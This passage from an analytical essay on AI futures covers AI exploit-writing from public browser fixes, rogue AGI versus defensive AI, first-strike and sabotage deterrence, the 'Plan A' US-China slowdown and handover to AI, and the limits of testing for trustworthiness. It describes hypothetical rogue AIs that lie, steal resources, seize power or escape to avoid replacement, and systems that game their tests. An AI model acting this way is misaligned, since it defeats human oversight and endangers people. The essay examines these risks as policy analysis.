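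How much a six-month head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they fix flaws. If a new model can find 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month, 240 will be left after four months and 118 after six. If they fix 60% a month, four will be left after six months, though an attacker may need only one.

Fixing a software flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task. The model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation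 and testing. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, though Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

The model had up to 48 hours for each attack and once needed only 12. Both browsers now release updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next update, an attacker who needed two days could exploit 71% of the flaws before the update came out, assuming fixes appeared at random times during the week. One who needed 12 hours could exploit 93%.

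Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. This should help, but it conflicts with Buterin's preference for open development that outsiders can check. Keeping them private also protects only people who update promptly, because AI is getting better at working out what was changed by examining the finished program. Anthropic has shown that one of its models can do this with Windows.

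Defenders may still have the advantage in the long run, because they can redesign software to remove whole classes of flaws, which nobody can do with the human body. The transition to that point is more worrying. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies have concluded that nobody can keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

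### Whether AIs that obey rules can stop AIs that don't

Better security would limit what a rogue AI could do, but somebody might still have to stop it. The rogue would not obey the law or wait for approval, as the defenders' AIs would. Byrnes, who has written an essay on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs, is strongly pessimistic about the defenders' chances.

He points out that a rogue AGI could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, blackouts and pandemics. It also wouldn't have to get companies and governments with different interests to agree on a plan. Human wars may be a poor guide to such a conflict, because the winners usually want to live in the territory afterwards. A rogue AGI might not need crops or breathable air, so it could threaten things its opponents need to survive.

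The law could also handicap defensive AIs. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has suggested that good AIs will stop bad ones, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that they might not be allowed to. People would be liable for what their defensive AIs did, so those AIs would have to act within the law. A defensive AI might, for example, find copies of a rogue AI on 500 private computers in 30 countries and need each owner's permission to delete them. If 90% of the owners agreed within a day, 50 copies would still be running, and each could make more.

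One reply is that the defenders would have far more resources. If they had half of the world's AI chips and the rogue had 1%, they could lose 90% of their effort to checks and approvals and still do five times as much work. This advantage matters most for jobs that many AIs can share, such as searching software for flaws or screening orders for dangerous DNA. It helps much less if the rogue can do something irreversible in an hour while the defenders need a day to get approval.

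Defenders might also have a head start, since careful developers could have the best models for months before anyone else. But if a leading developer's own newest model went rogue, it would have the head start instead. The first rogues might be fairly weak too. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might try to escape even with a poor chance of success, because waiting would be worse. People could then learn from its failure, as they have from the break-ins of 2026.

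The defenders' AIs may not have to wait for approval often. In the discussion of *Four visions of transformative AI success*, one commenter expects that helper AIs could do the equivalent of many months' work without any human contact, while other AIs monitored them. Governments could also authorise some actions in advance, such as cutting off an infected data centre. Each such permission would make the defenders faster but harder to control, and if their AIs shared a serious flaw, AIs that might go rogue would already have access to the world's most important systems.

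Byrnes also worries that some people won't listen to good advice. Someone whose AI warned of a danger might ignore the warning, or replace the AI with a more flattering one. Defenders with enough time, money and authority could probably handle many rogues, but some would use those advantages badly, and in biology a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### When the first to attack wins

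Herd thinks this path could fail even if every AGI did exactly what its owner wanted. He expects the first AGIs to follow instructions, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because mistakes are easier to correct in such systems. If AI advances fairly gradually, the first AGI's owner probably won't be able to shut down every rival project safely. Trying might start a nuclear war, and the owner might be too afraid to try. More and more people would therefore get AGIs that could improve themselves.

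Eventually, one of them might tell an AGI to hide, build automated factories, make itself more intelligent and invent new weapons. Herd thinks whoever did this first and most ruthlessly would probably win, because setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would prefer peace. The game has only one round, so nobody can punish an attacker later.

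The risk of an attack rises quickly with the number of owners. If each had a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, five owners would have about a 40% chance of at least one attack in ten years. With 100 owners, the chance would be 63% in the first year alone.

A commenter objected that if the first attacker wins, the first owner of an AGI should be able to stop everyone else, and if that is too hard, a later attacker should find it hard too. Herd answered that an attack could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so responsible owners might keep putting it off. That is possible, but the argument then depends on attacks being terrible enough to deter careful people and effective enough to tempt reckless ones.

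Others doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biology. If defences could absorb a first strike and the survivors could retaliate, attacking would no longer be the best choice, which is a good reason to build the kind of defences Buterin wants. AGIs might also warn their owners that a war would be disastrous and help them find a better arrangement. Countries have avoided nuclear war for decades, which offers some hope, but only nine of them have nuclear weapons. Herd believes people could survive with a handful of AGIs under different governments, though not indefinitely unless somebody finds a better way to cooperate. He now hopes that the first people to have an AGI will see the danger and agree to stop others from building more.

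### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also prevent any superintelligence from being built by threatening to sabotage projects that get too close. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could first spy on a rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and finally bomb them. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include the power supply as well as the computers.

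Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats already shape the situation, because a large AI project is much easier to sabotage than to protect. To make the arrangement more stable, they propose that governments explain in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection. Countries could meanwhile keep developing and using weaker AI.

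The threat works only if leaders believe it. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, staying below the limit at 40, and losing its project to sabotage at 10. Racing is the better choice unless the government thinks sabotage has at least a two-thirds chance of success. A government that hid its project, or learned to build superintelligence with far fewer chips, might think the chance was much lower.

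Timing is a more serious problem. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. To stop a rival's superintelligence, a government has to act before it exists, using uncertain information about how close the rival is. If the government acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary AI project, and if it waits too long, its threat may be useless. Even successful sabotage might delay the rival by only months, after which it could rebuild somewhere better protected.

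Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an overwhelming advantage, so governments should try to make the impulse to sabotage less dangerous. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. The threat also wouldn't deter a small group with an open-weight model, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models away from such groups. Their plan would therefore allow several powerful AI projects, but far fewer than Buterin's.

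If deterrence did work, the superpowers could remain just below superintelligence for a long time, each afraid to let the other go further. They would still need to agree on when and how anyone could safely proceed.

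## The case for a negotiated slowdown followed by a handover

If governments kept one another just short of superintelligence by threatening sabotage, they would eventually need a safe way to go further. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed plan for doing so, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, spend the 2030s making it safe and spreading its benefits, and give AI systems final authority over some decisions in about 2040. The plan is meant to avoid both an uncontrolled race and a delay so long that the agreement collapses before the handover.

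Plan A is a year-by-year story with supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. It assumes that the US government decides wisely, while other countries follow their own interests, even when that means obstructing the United States. It recommends policies without predicting that governments will adopt them, but it does predict what would happen if they did. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that its authors see a 5–20% chance of governments adopting Plan A or something like it.

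The authors chose a story because they think most AI policies turn out not to work when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. While writing, they often found that two good ideas were inconsistent and had to choose between them. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asks supporters of other plans to write scenarios too. Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, replies that a detailed story can seem more coherent than it is and can blur the difference between what will happen and what should happen. The authors admit the blurring, but the detail has still been useful because it has given critics specific numbers and mechanisms to challenge.

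### The agreement and the chips

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI systems convinces American leaders that they can't control the technology while companies are racing. The leaders fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, so they propose joint rules. China accepts, partly because it shares some of their worries and partly because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie.

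Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, explains how it could in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of new AI chips. Few factories make these chips, so inspectors from both countries could check that each factory supplied only licensed customers.

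The governments would also trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the others. By the proposal's estimate, these methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could see how they were being used. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $10–100 million for one that cost $10 billion.

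Someone might try to avoid inspection by linking ordinary phones and computers together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might be able to commandeer that many, but it couldn't do so secretly.

Under the agreement, each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no world regulator. Companies would have to publish their research on how to build and train AI, so everyone could see the results. If one government disliked a method, it would try to persuade the others to ban it. By 2030 most countries would have joined a consortium that offered them access to AI, data centres and a share of the new wealth. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the scenario,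 lists wide distribution of AI among the consortium's principles.

To discourage anyone from breaking the agreement, each superpower would be able to destroy most of the other's computing power. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received permission from the other country. If the agreement failed, both sides would lose the data centres they had built since signing it, so a new race would start with roughly the computing power of 2029.

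### Why the authors fear going too slowly

The proposal's main argument against having the two countries stay at a safe level for a century is that the agreement probably wouldn't last. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals for decades under START and its successor, New START, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only an 8% chance of surviving for 50.

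Hidden chips also limit how long the slowdown can last. If China or the United States kept 1.5% of its chips secret and used them to develop military AI, the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This gives the two countries some time, but the legal projects have to achieve something before the hidden ones catch up.

Inspection would become harder as training became cheaper, a trend that MIRI's draft treaty would slow by banning some research. Once a university department's computers were enough to train a dangerous model, governments would have to search everywhere or slow technological progress in general. Proponents of a negotiated slowdown would rather complete the handover before that becomes necessary.

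Alexander adds a consideration missing from the main scenario. Alignment research would gradually reduce the risk from AI, while the accumulated risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would keep growing. At some point, waiting longer would do more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away, not centuries.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of effort developers can devote to safety matters more than the length of the slowdown. A company that put half its research into safety for three years would do three times as much safety work as one that put in 5% for ten years. The article also considers a breakdown of the agreement a bigger danger than secret projects.

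### A rising ceiling and a pause

The agreement begins with a pause on new models in 2029, though people can keep using existing ones. In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek start training again in the monitored data centres. Their models must stay below a ceiling on capability, which the United States and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. Anyone in the world can use the results.

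Under the proposal, most of the progress would come from adding chips rather than inventing better algorithms, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them. Nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm, and a secret project could use one that leaked.

The ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. They are still cheaper and faster than people, and there can be billions of them. Until people have good reason to trust them, the systems stay in secure data centres under constant monitoring. On the proposal's assumptions, this would be enough for AIs at this level but not for a superintelligence. Many of the systems work on alignment. The aim is to produce, by about 2040, AIs that people can verify are trustworthy.

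If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely. A society with billions of expert-level AIs would hardly stagnate while it waited, which is one of the plan's best features. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped at today's level, it would transform the world about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years. A long pause in Plan A would therefore give up much less than a long halt today, provided the agreement survived.

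Kokotajlo argues that the plan is better than the alternatives, but he doesn't claim that it is safe. He puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He also expects that in reality people won't solve these problems in time.

### Growth with few jobs

The scenario's economic figures are the authors' predictions for a world that follows the plan, and they are extreme.

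| Year in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| 2033 | The US government starts paying every citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year |
| 2035 | AI and robots do about 85% of all work, the economy doubles each year, and the dividend reaches $1.6 million |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |

World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. The dividend grows even faster because it depends on the supply of computing power. Paying $1.6 million to everyone in the United States would cost about $540 trillion a year, more than four times current world output. ITmedia gives a lower figure, around $1 million per person.

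Under this plan, countries would cap the use of computing power and trade permits for it, limiting growth to one doubling a year. Without a limit, growth could start a new arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Governments would also confine the fastest growth to special economic zones, where inspectors from other countries could look for weapons.

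Krier doubts that the economy will grow by anything like 50% in 2032. He thinks the AI Futures Project assumes too quickly that once AI can do a task, robots will be reliable, legal and fully integrated into businesses. The project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that it has explained its reasoning at length and that he doesn't engage with it. One author suggested in the discussion that such disagreements usually come down to how capable people expect AI to become. A reader answered that people can agree about capability and still disagree about how much it would change the world.

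The plan's appeal depends partly on million-dollar dividends, though the case for slowing down does not, since a race could be dangerous whether or not the economy doubled every year. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* quotes Kokotajlo saying "We're not exactly de-growthers," and suggests that prosperity may persuade more people than fear. If the economy grew by 5% a year instead, many voters who had lost their jobs would receive little in return.

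### What passes to AIs in 2040

Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which covers the few decisions that could wreck everything else, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Humans keep the policy layer, the ordinary business of government, so an American president could still raise taxes, reform schools or sign a trade agreement. But if the president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. ITmedia describes a broader transfer that includes control of infrastructure and the armed forces.

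On this view, humans would by then be the greater danger, because a future president or general secretary might secretly break the agreement or start a war, while an aligned AI would not. The handover would therefore remove most of the reasons for hurrying. In the scenario, the AIs start building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says that if they wanted to take until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them.

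The AIs would have different values and would negotiate over their differences. Each country might choose the values of its AIs or leave the choice to companies and individuals. Once superintelligence arrived, it would help human governments plan the longer-term future, including how to divide up space.

This transfers less power than supporters of a sovereign AI propose, because the AIs mainly prevent things. However, the boundary between the two layers could be hard to maintain. If a parliament voted to cut the electricity supply to the AIs' data centres, the vote might be ordinary energy policy or an attack on the system that prevents nuclear war. Whoever decided which layer the vote belonged to would have the final say over both. If the AIs decided, voters could not end the arrangement without the AIs' consent.

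A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls a handover in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and would prefer a simple halt because it has fewer parts that can fail. Another replies that no halt could last for millennia, and that when it ended, people would face the same choices again, perhaps with a stronger China. Plan A's authors take a halt seriously. They call it Plan S, and one of them says it might even be better than Plan A.

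### More chips, and a faster race if the agreement fails

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the plan could make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. The agreement slows the improvement of algorithms but lets companies keep adding chips. If it collapsed, companies could use all those chips for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

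Davidson starts from the authors' own estimate that ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about five times as fast. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

| When the agreement fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
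| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The added chips do help against secret projects. If the legal supply grew 100-fold and the hidden 1.5% didn't grow at all, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015%. But adding chips also makes it more tempting to break the agreement openly.

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to prevent this. Davidson points out that a country would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days or even hours. It would also have to destroy the other side's chip factories and robots, since these could quickly build replacements. His biggest doubt is whether any country would carry out the attack. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking in a nuclear stand-off would, under Plan A, discourage them from punishing a cheat, because the punisher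 would lose its own data centres and much of its economy in return.

For example, suppose Chinese leaders catch the United States cheating, and suppose they value keeping China's economy intact at 100, losing most of it at 30, and a takeover by American AI at 0. Destruction guarantees them 30, so they would choose it only if they thought the chance of a takeover was above 70%. Leaders who were unsure might wait for more evidence, and a few days' delay could be too long.

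The evidence might be disputed. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous. A country might also order the destruction of data centres for other reasons. If its economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres.

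Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give AIs control over an act of war years before the planned handover, when people weren't yet sure they could trust them.

He leans towards another order of events, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. They could allow more chips later if they had to, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be very unpopular. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects and that the resulting AIs might reason in ways people can't read. He isn't sure which order is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

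A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's scenario made a more drastic proposal, that governments destroy many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. The reader estimates that rebuilding would take 10–20 years, so a breakdown of the agreement would be much less urgent. An author replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more in a world that had given up the rest.

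### Whether China would accept the bargain

The scenario expects China to accept because the alternative is losing to the United States. 1a3orn is less sure that China will fall behind, or that its leaders would believe it had. When the scenario came out, 1a3orn put the American lead at about eight months and noted that China was ahead in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The gap may be narrower now. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, though American companies have stronger unreleased models.

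An author concedes that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but reasonably replies that the United States would then have more, because the country that is falling behind usually benefits most from a tie. An agreement may be easiest when neither side is confident of winning, but the scenario depends on China recognising that it is behind while there is still time to negotiate.

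Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections can't produce an agreement if one side dislikes the terms. He thinks Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they controlled. Joining the consortium would expose their research, restrict their armed forces and weaken the Communist Party. Another reader of the scenario complains that it equates the interests of the Chinese people with those of Xi Jinping's inner circle. An agreement could make ordinary citizens rich and still leave their leaders with less power. One reply is that those leaders would lose far more if the United States built superintelligence first.

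Some evidence suggests that China's leaders take the risks seriously. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July 2026 that China was considering restrictions on its most capable models, possibly including open-weight releases, and that Xi had mentioned loss of control in a speech. But restricting its own companies is a much smaller step than admitting foreign inspectors or putting its data centres where a rival can destroy them.

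China might also agree and then cheat. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that signing and running a secret project would be a win for China whatever happened, because the agreement would slow America down. Plan A predicts that secret projects would fall behind the public ones. Davidson worries that China would gain ground even without cheating. Its share of the world's computing power would rise from 8% before the agreement to 20% by 2040, while the United States' share would fall from 80% to 35%. If the race then resumed, China would have a much better chance of winning it, and he thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still believes that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this one.

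### Settling disagreements

Even willing governments would disagree about what to allow. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, because safety tests before release mean little if a model can learn new abilities afterwards. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

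1a3orn thinks a real agreement would have a procedure for such disputes, as the World Trade Organization does. Without one, leaders who signed would be putting their economies at a rival's mercy and hoping each dispute ended well. There is also little reason to expect wise decisions from a process that gives the strongest countries the most weight. If the two governments had three serious disputes a year, each with a 1% chance of ending the agreement, it would have only a 72% chance of lasting 11 years.

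An author replies that the group considered a more formal structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that even open bargaining would be better than today's secrecy. Open bargaining probably would be better for the world as a whole, but a government would still have to be willing to sign, which is the problem 1a3orn raised.

### Publishing how AI works

Open bargaining would work better if everyone had the same facts. Plan A therefore requires "total research transparency". Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see and could run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay private, and nobody, including the company's own researchers, would have direct access to the models' parameters.

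Ajeya Cotra supports this in Planned Obsolescence, drawing on her work at METR, the evaluator that Anthropic invited to investigate its break-ins. For a report on the risks at several AI companies, METR had to decide in advance what to ask and show how each question related to misalignment. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors, without seeing the plans. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When outside experts joined the discussion, they raised many points the group had missed.

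Full transparency would let outsiders find problems they hadn't thought to ask about. It would also make rules easier to enforce, because researchers at rival companies would notice violations and have a strong incentive to report them. And it would make it harder for a company to secretly make its models loyal to its own executives. Cotra nevertheless expects governments to settle for less, probably outside auditors, because full transparency would destroy some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world and much of America's lead over China.

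Krier argues that companies won't invest in new algorithms if they have to give them away. The authors agree but consider this an advantage, because they want algorithms to improve slowly. Transparency might not slow progress much, since some researchers like to publish and would gladly work for a company that let them. A commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has accepted that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

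Regulators might struggle to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. American officials suspect that the method also makes the model more intelligent, but they have only 200 staff and dozens of other complaints. By the time they raise the matter with India, several companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress to less than half its normal speed. This is one of the more convincing criticisms because it doesn't depend on anyone cheating on a large scale.

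### Government power and private companies

Krier also thinks the plan gives governments too much power. He describes it as nationalisation in practice and compares it to central planning, with a small elite deciding which research to allow and how many chips and robots the world may have. In his view, the worst abuses in history have come more often from states than from businesses, and inspectors looking for violations of the agreement won't necessarily notice abuses by governments.

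The authors reply that AI companies would stay private, compete with one another and choose their own alignment methods, while regulators banned only the most dangerous research. More companies and countries would have advanced AI than in a race. They add that the US government can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to stop it from selling a model.

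Some readers thought this reply treated honest disagreements as misrepresentations. One pointed out that a president who used those powers today would suffer serious political damage and might lose in court, so the powers aren't equivalent to a permanent system of control. An author later accepted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to use their power badly.

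A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made nearly the opposite criticism. The reader argued that if AI became the main issue in an election and voters disliked AI companies, a candidate could promise to take the companies over, and that Plan A doesn't consider this possibility. The reader also doubted that a government would sign an agreement about the most dangerous technology in the world and then leave it in private hands. If the reader is right, Plan A might start as intended but turn into a national project, with the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

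Surveillance is a related problem because officials would have physical access to nearly all AI computing, and in the scenario people use AI for almost everything, including running businesses and planning election campaigns. 1a3orn notes that the plan guarantees full privacy for only 100,000 top-end chips' worth of computing worldwide, about a millionth of the total, while allowing 100 billion chips' worth with no such guarantee. The agreement includes no penalty for a government that violates even this limited guarantee.

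An author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a halt, and that the plan would still work with much more private computing. The second point is more reassuring, because governments could then fix much of the problem before signing. But another commenter argued that the United States and China would have little reason to include privacy protections, because both would have more power without them.

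### Trusting the experts, and what happens if progress stalls

The plan also depends on AIs that are capable enough to transform the economy but not to take it over. One reader doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years with millions of human-level AIs. An author replied that if people couldn't control systems at the level of top experts, the pause should come earlier, at whatever level they could control. An earlier pause would be safer, but people would have to recognise the limit before passing it. It would also mean slower growth and less help with alignment.

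Another reader would stop AI development now, apart from narrow uses such as drug development, and let society absorb the AI of 2026 over the next 50 to 100 years. The authors think this would leave researchers with weaker tools and that such a long agreement would probably fail. Krier similarly argues that if developers had stopped at GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, people would understand AI far less well than they do now. The authors agree, so they want to continue until just before the systems become uncontrollable, which leaves little margin for error.

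AI might also progress more slowly than the plan predicts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted the plan to include adjustments for that case. If progress stalled below the ceiling on its own, the ceiling would do no harm, but countries would already have published valuable research and moved their data centres abroad for little benefit. According to Alexander, the timetable is meant to be provisional, with a faster or slower pace recommended as evidence arrives. A treaty would need to make such changes easy, but that would also make it easier to weaken.

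### Plan A and politics in December 2026

Semafor compared the politics of Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put humanity's interests first. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't endorse the plan either, but thinks it deserves serious work. Governments have done a good deal since the plan came out, though nothing close to the agreement it describes.

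The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 contains voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due in January. Auditors could become the basis of the more limited transparency that Cotra expects. But the companies hire these auditors themselves, whereas Plan A would let a rival government inspect their data centres.

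Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | How it compares with Plan A |
|---|---|---|
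| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Could help the government understand AI but has no ceiling |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Controls releases, while Plan A also controls training |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Comes closest to a rising ceiling, but only in the United States |

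Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter so far. The European Union already has binding rules, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

International efforts are weaker. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies had promised in the Paris Call to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework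 with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His appeal might bring governments together, but Plan A depends on the United States and China.

Winning support for the handover may be even harder than winning it for the slowdown. Mowshowitz describes a growing dispute in late 2026 over "handoverism", the idea of planning for AIs to take charge. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied supporting it. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. A politician who proposed Plan A today would have to defend both an agreement with China and a date for giving AIs control of nuclear weapons.

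Governments could prepare without accepting either. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that work on inspection technology and diplomacy start now, so that a slowdown is possible if it becomes necessary. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China so that it has more time and a stronger negotiating position. Plan A would eventually give up most of that lead, so the two approaches share their first steps but aim for different outcomes.

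Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American ones, he expects that slowing the leaders would slow China too. An early step would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. The SAFE AI Act would authorize the government to set its own limits, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. In its shortened forecasts of November 2026, however, the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

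## Whether an AGI can be shown to be trustworthy before it is given power

If AI is about to replace the best human researchers, people will soon have to decide how far to trust it. Every path that ends with a powerful AI relies on evidence that people gather while the AI is still weak or restricted, because they may be unable to act on what they learn once it has power. Supporters of helper AI need evidence that an obedient system will stay obedient, and supporters of a sovereign AI need evidence that its values are good. Plan A pauses development for several years partly to look for such evidence.

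People who think an AGI can be shown to be trustworthy before it is given power tend to favour building one under some conditions. Those who think this will never be possible have good reason to want a permanent ban. Many supporters of a temporary halt think people could learn to recognise a trustworthy AGI, but not as fast as companies are trying to build one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI does something seriously harmful in a share *p* of the situations it meets. If researchers test it in *n* independent situations, the chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

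*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. A system with that record could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. It might also never fail, and the tests can't tell these cases apart.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
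| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01, or a 1% chance of one |

If a single failure could be catastrophic, only the last row is reassuring. Developers have records on that scale. For example, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after the 2026 break-ins. But most of the models' activity in such transcripts is presumably routine.

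The trials also have to be independent. Researchers might reach 3,000 by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the AI's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, this is closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains that this assumption fails for AI because many different rules fit the same training examples equally well but give different results in other situations. The coin-collecting system described earlier would have passed any number of tests that left the coin in its usual place.

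Tests of an AGI most obviously lack a real chance to seize power. Researchers can't include one because they might be unable to end the test if the AI took it. They can simulate one, but that works only if the AI sometimes believes the simulation is real.

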